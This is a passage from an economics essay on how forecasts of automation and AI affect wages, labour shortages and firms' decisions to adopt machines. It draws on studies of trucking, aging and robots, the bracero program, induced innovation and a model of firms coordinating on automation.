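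Sarah O'Connor made the argument about trucking in the Financial Times in 2026. Salman also raises it as a possible consequence of his license findings, but does not test it. Drivers with stronger robotaxi ties earned 2.6% more. Even if all of that was a premium for risk, it would change the decision to automate only where a driverless system cost up to 2.6% more than a driver used to.

Teamsters' relative pay rose before trucks replaced them, which could have hastened the switch. But trucks were already spreading before that rise, and the war then did more to spread them than teamsters' pay could have. Cavounidis and colleagues' model can't be used to test whether higher pay had this effect, because workers' pay in the model has no effect on when the technology arrives.

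### The shortage has to last

Higher pay cannot make a machine work. Cavounidis and colleagues point out that trucks needed better roads, which depended on local governments' willingness to pay for them.

The buyer also has to expect the shortage to continue. An industrial robot lasts about 12 years on average, according to an International Federation of Robotics estimate used in *Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021). Suppose the machine that costs 54 a year lasts that long and the employer can't resell it. The employer saves 1.3 in each year that recruits demand 55.3 and loses 4 in each year after pay returns to 50. Ignoring interest, the purchase breaks even only if the scare lasts about nine of the 12 years. A careful employer would therefore buy a machine because of a rumor only if it were much cheaper.

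Software that a company rents by the month or pays for by use carries less of this risk. The company can switch to it during a brief shortage and switch back to people afterwards, if it can still find them.

### Scarce workers do bring machines

Countries with aging workforces provide the best evidence for the second half of the loop. Industrial robots mostly replace younger and middle-aged production workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared the growth in robots from 1993 to 2014 in 60 countries with the change in the ratio of people aged 56 and over to those aged 21 to 55. A rise of 10 percentage points in that ratio was associated with 1.6 more robots per 1,000 workers, compared with an average increase of about 3. Aging accounted for about 35% of the differences in robot growth between countries. South Korea, which is aging fast, had 19.7 robots per 1,000 industrial workers in 2014, compared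 with 8.4 in the United States.

Robots might change a country's age structure, for example by discouraging young immigrants, so Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted aging from birth rates between 1950 and 1985. They found a very similar pattern. Aging also had no effect on the use of manual machine tools or computers, so the aging countries were not just buying more equipment of every kind.

Current and expected aging predicted robot adoption, while past aging did not. Manufacturers therefore seem to buy machines for labor shortages they can foresee, as they would have to if an announcement were to bring about automation by scaring workers away. But they can foresee a shortage from aging by counting the children who will be workers in twenty years. A shortage caused by fear of automation can end when the fear does, and no study shows whether employers buy machines in response to one.

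To raise the pay of American farm workers, the US government ended the bracero program at the end of 1964, leaving farms with a sudden labor shortage. Almost half a million Mexicans a year had done seasonal farm work under the program. In *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017) calculated how much pay should have risen in a state where braceros made up 30% of seasonal farm labor. It should have risen by about 12% if farms changed nothing else, and by about 3% if they could adjust only the amount of equipment they used. If they could switch to a method that needed fewer workers, pay need not have risen at all.

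Pay rose no faster in the states that lost the most braceros than elsewhere. Clemens and colleagues think mechanization was an important reason, though they call their evidence suggestive. Their model predicts that farms would grow less of any crop that had no suitable machine.

The same would happen in the example. Employers who can get a machine for 54 will not pay a recruit 55.3, so pay stops rising at 54. If the machine cost 51, pay would hardly rise at all, even though recruits had stopped coming. An obsolescence rent should therefore be easiest to see where no machine is nearly ready, and its absence is poor evidence that a prediction had no effect.

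The removal of foreign truck drivers is creating a similar shortage now, so if driverless trucks spread quickly, that would not show that forecasts were the cause.

Higher pay may also lead inventors to make better machines. In *Induced Automation Innovation*, Hémous, Olsen and colleagues (2024) combined data on pay in 41 countries with data on where machinery makers sell their products. When low-skilled pay in a maker's markets rose by 1%, its automation patents rose by 2% to 5%, while its other machinery patents did not respond. At that rate, a rise in pay from 50 to 55.3 would produce 21% to 53% more automation patents. But this assumes that every low-skilled worker in those markets gets the raise, so a scare in one occupation would have a much smaller effect. It is also unclear whether high pay for programmers or lawyers speeds up the development of AI. According to the University of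 Zurich, the researchers want more work on that question.

### A second loop, through customers

Expectations can also lead companies to automate by changing their sales forecasts. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) models a city where law firms, accountants and design studios all use AI already. Each firm can keep a full team working with AI, or cut staff and let AI do more of the work. Staff spend part of their pay at other local firms, so each firm's layoffs reduce the others' sales.

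In an invented example, a full team costs a firm 100 a year, and automating halves that. Each firm sells 130 to customers outside the city, plus an amount equal to half the average local firm's payroll. After paying the AI supplier, a firm with a full team keeps 90 cents of each dollar of sales. An automated firm keeps 60 cents, because it buys more AI and clients value its service less. The savings from layoffs go to owners who live elsewhere. Each firm's profit therefore depends on whether the others automate.

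| | Others keep their teams (sales of 180) | Others automate (sales of 155) |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps its team | 62 | 39.5 |
| Firm automates | 58 | 43 |

Each firm does best by doing what the others do. If all of them keep their teams, each earns a profit of 62, and if all of them automate, each earns 43. Once all have automated, no firm gains by rebuilding its team alone, because its profit would fall to 39.5.

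Banerjee and Wang then let firms reorganize at different times, so each firm has to guess what the others will do before its next chance to change. Suppose that chance comes every two years on average, firms discount the future at 10% a year, and switching is free. With the numbers above, if between 2% and 86% of firms still have full teams at the start, the city could move toward either automation or full teams, depending on which one firms expect the others to choose. Switching costs narrow this range.

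A prediction that all offices will soon automate could push a city toward the worse outcome if enough managers thought other managers believed it. This is an extrapolation from the paper, which takes expectations as given and has no data on actual cities. The paper's result also depends on laid-off workers failing to replace their lost pay locally. When the model lets wages fall as firms cut staff, teams become cheaper to keep, and the city gets trapped in the worse outcome in fewer cases.

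### What holds the machines back

Falling pay can also stop the first loop. The machine operator whose employer threatened to replace her accepted 72.5 instead of 80, and the employer never bought the machine. *There is power in general equilibrium* (2023) extends this to a whole economy and finds that when workers lose bargaining power, labor becomes cheap enough to make some machinery unnecessary. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes a related effect: displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs and push pay down, so each further layoff saves less. It adds that if pay fell almost to the cost of the AI, even people who kept their jobs would have little to spend.

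An announcement could slow automation where employers mostly bargain with staff who can't easily leave, and speed it up where employers depend on a steady flow of recruits.

A pay premium also brings people back. Older workers took up driving horses when younger ones stayed away, and truck driving is even easier to enter. Salman cites research showing that people without a job are the largest group of new truckers. They have no safe job to give up, so they need a much smaller premium, and a recession could fill the vacancies even if the forecasts were alarming.

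Workers can slow automation by not helping to make it work. Suppose a worker earns 55.3 a year but would earn 20 if a machine succeeded, and her help in setting it up would raise its chance of success by 10 percentage points. Helping would lower her expected earnings by about 3.5 a year, so she has good reason to withhold what she knows unless her employer pays her more than that or guarantees her job. The dock employers of 1960 bought cooperation this way. Ma's study of employee reviews suggests that companies that announce AI layoffs make their staff more hostile to the tools, which they then need those staff to use.

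Contact with the tools may reduce the hostility. Among the German tax firms in *Beliefs about Bots*, experience with AI seemed to be associated with lower staff turnover, though firms that treat their staff well may also be quicker to adopt it. Fear has certainly outpaced use. Fortune (2026) cited Goldman Sachs figures from March showing that fewer than 19% of American workplaces had adopted AI. This figure doesn't show that fear slowed adoption, since many companies had not found a use for AI.

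Laws and contracts can eliminate the saving from automation. If a rule requires a person in every driverless truck, the company pays 104 (54 for the machine and 50 for the person), and no plausible shortage of drivers would make that worthwhile. But few truckers have a union contract that could impose such a rule. Salman puts union membership among American drivers below 10%, and it is rarest in the long-haul companies whose work is easiest to automate. Insurers may matter more in some trades. The Irish Times' *Yes, AI could steal your job* (2026) reports that they are nervous about covering fully autonomous systems in radiology, because a faulty system could make mistakes far faster than a doctor could.

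Laying people off too soon can make automation harder to install, because the company loses the staff who could have told it where the software fails. It may then have to rebuild its workforce, as Klarna did when it started recruiting human agents again. Banerjee and Wang note that rebuilding means paying for recruitment and training, and restoring routines that nobody wrote down. Early layoffs can also make automation more attractive, because recruits see the job as riskier and want more pay. If the layoffs raise the young man's estimate of the danger from 30% to 40%, he will want 57.5 instead of 55.3.

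### Too early or too late

The young man loses 24.7 if he ignores a true forecast, more than the 10.6 gain he forgoes if he believes a false one. For a worker close to retirement, leaving too early is the bigger mistake.

How suddenly automation arrives also matters. According to Fortune, MIT researchers expect workers to see AI's effects coming rather than face abrupt jumps. If so, waiting is fairly safe for people who can change jobs in a few months, but a student choosing a degree can't wait. Preparing also burdens people whether or not the forecast comes true. The worried drivers in Salman's data, for example, were working longer hours even though no driverless truck was competing with them.

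When a company acts too early, it usually harms its staff and customers first. If a union had not challenged the cuts at Commonwealth Bank, most of the affected staff would probably have found other work or been unemployed by the time the bank noticed its mistake. Shareholders are the first to suffer if a company acts too late, but staff may suffer more in the end, since a business that loses its customers to an automated rival often cuts jobs with little warning.

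A hospital that trains too many radiologists bears the cost itself, while one that trains too few leaves patients waiting for results.
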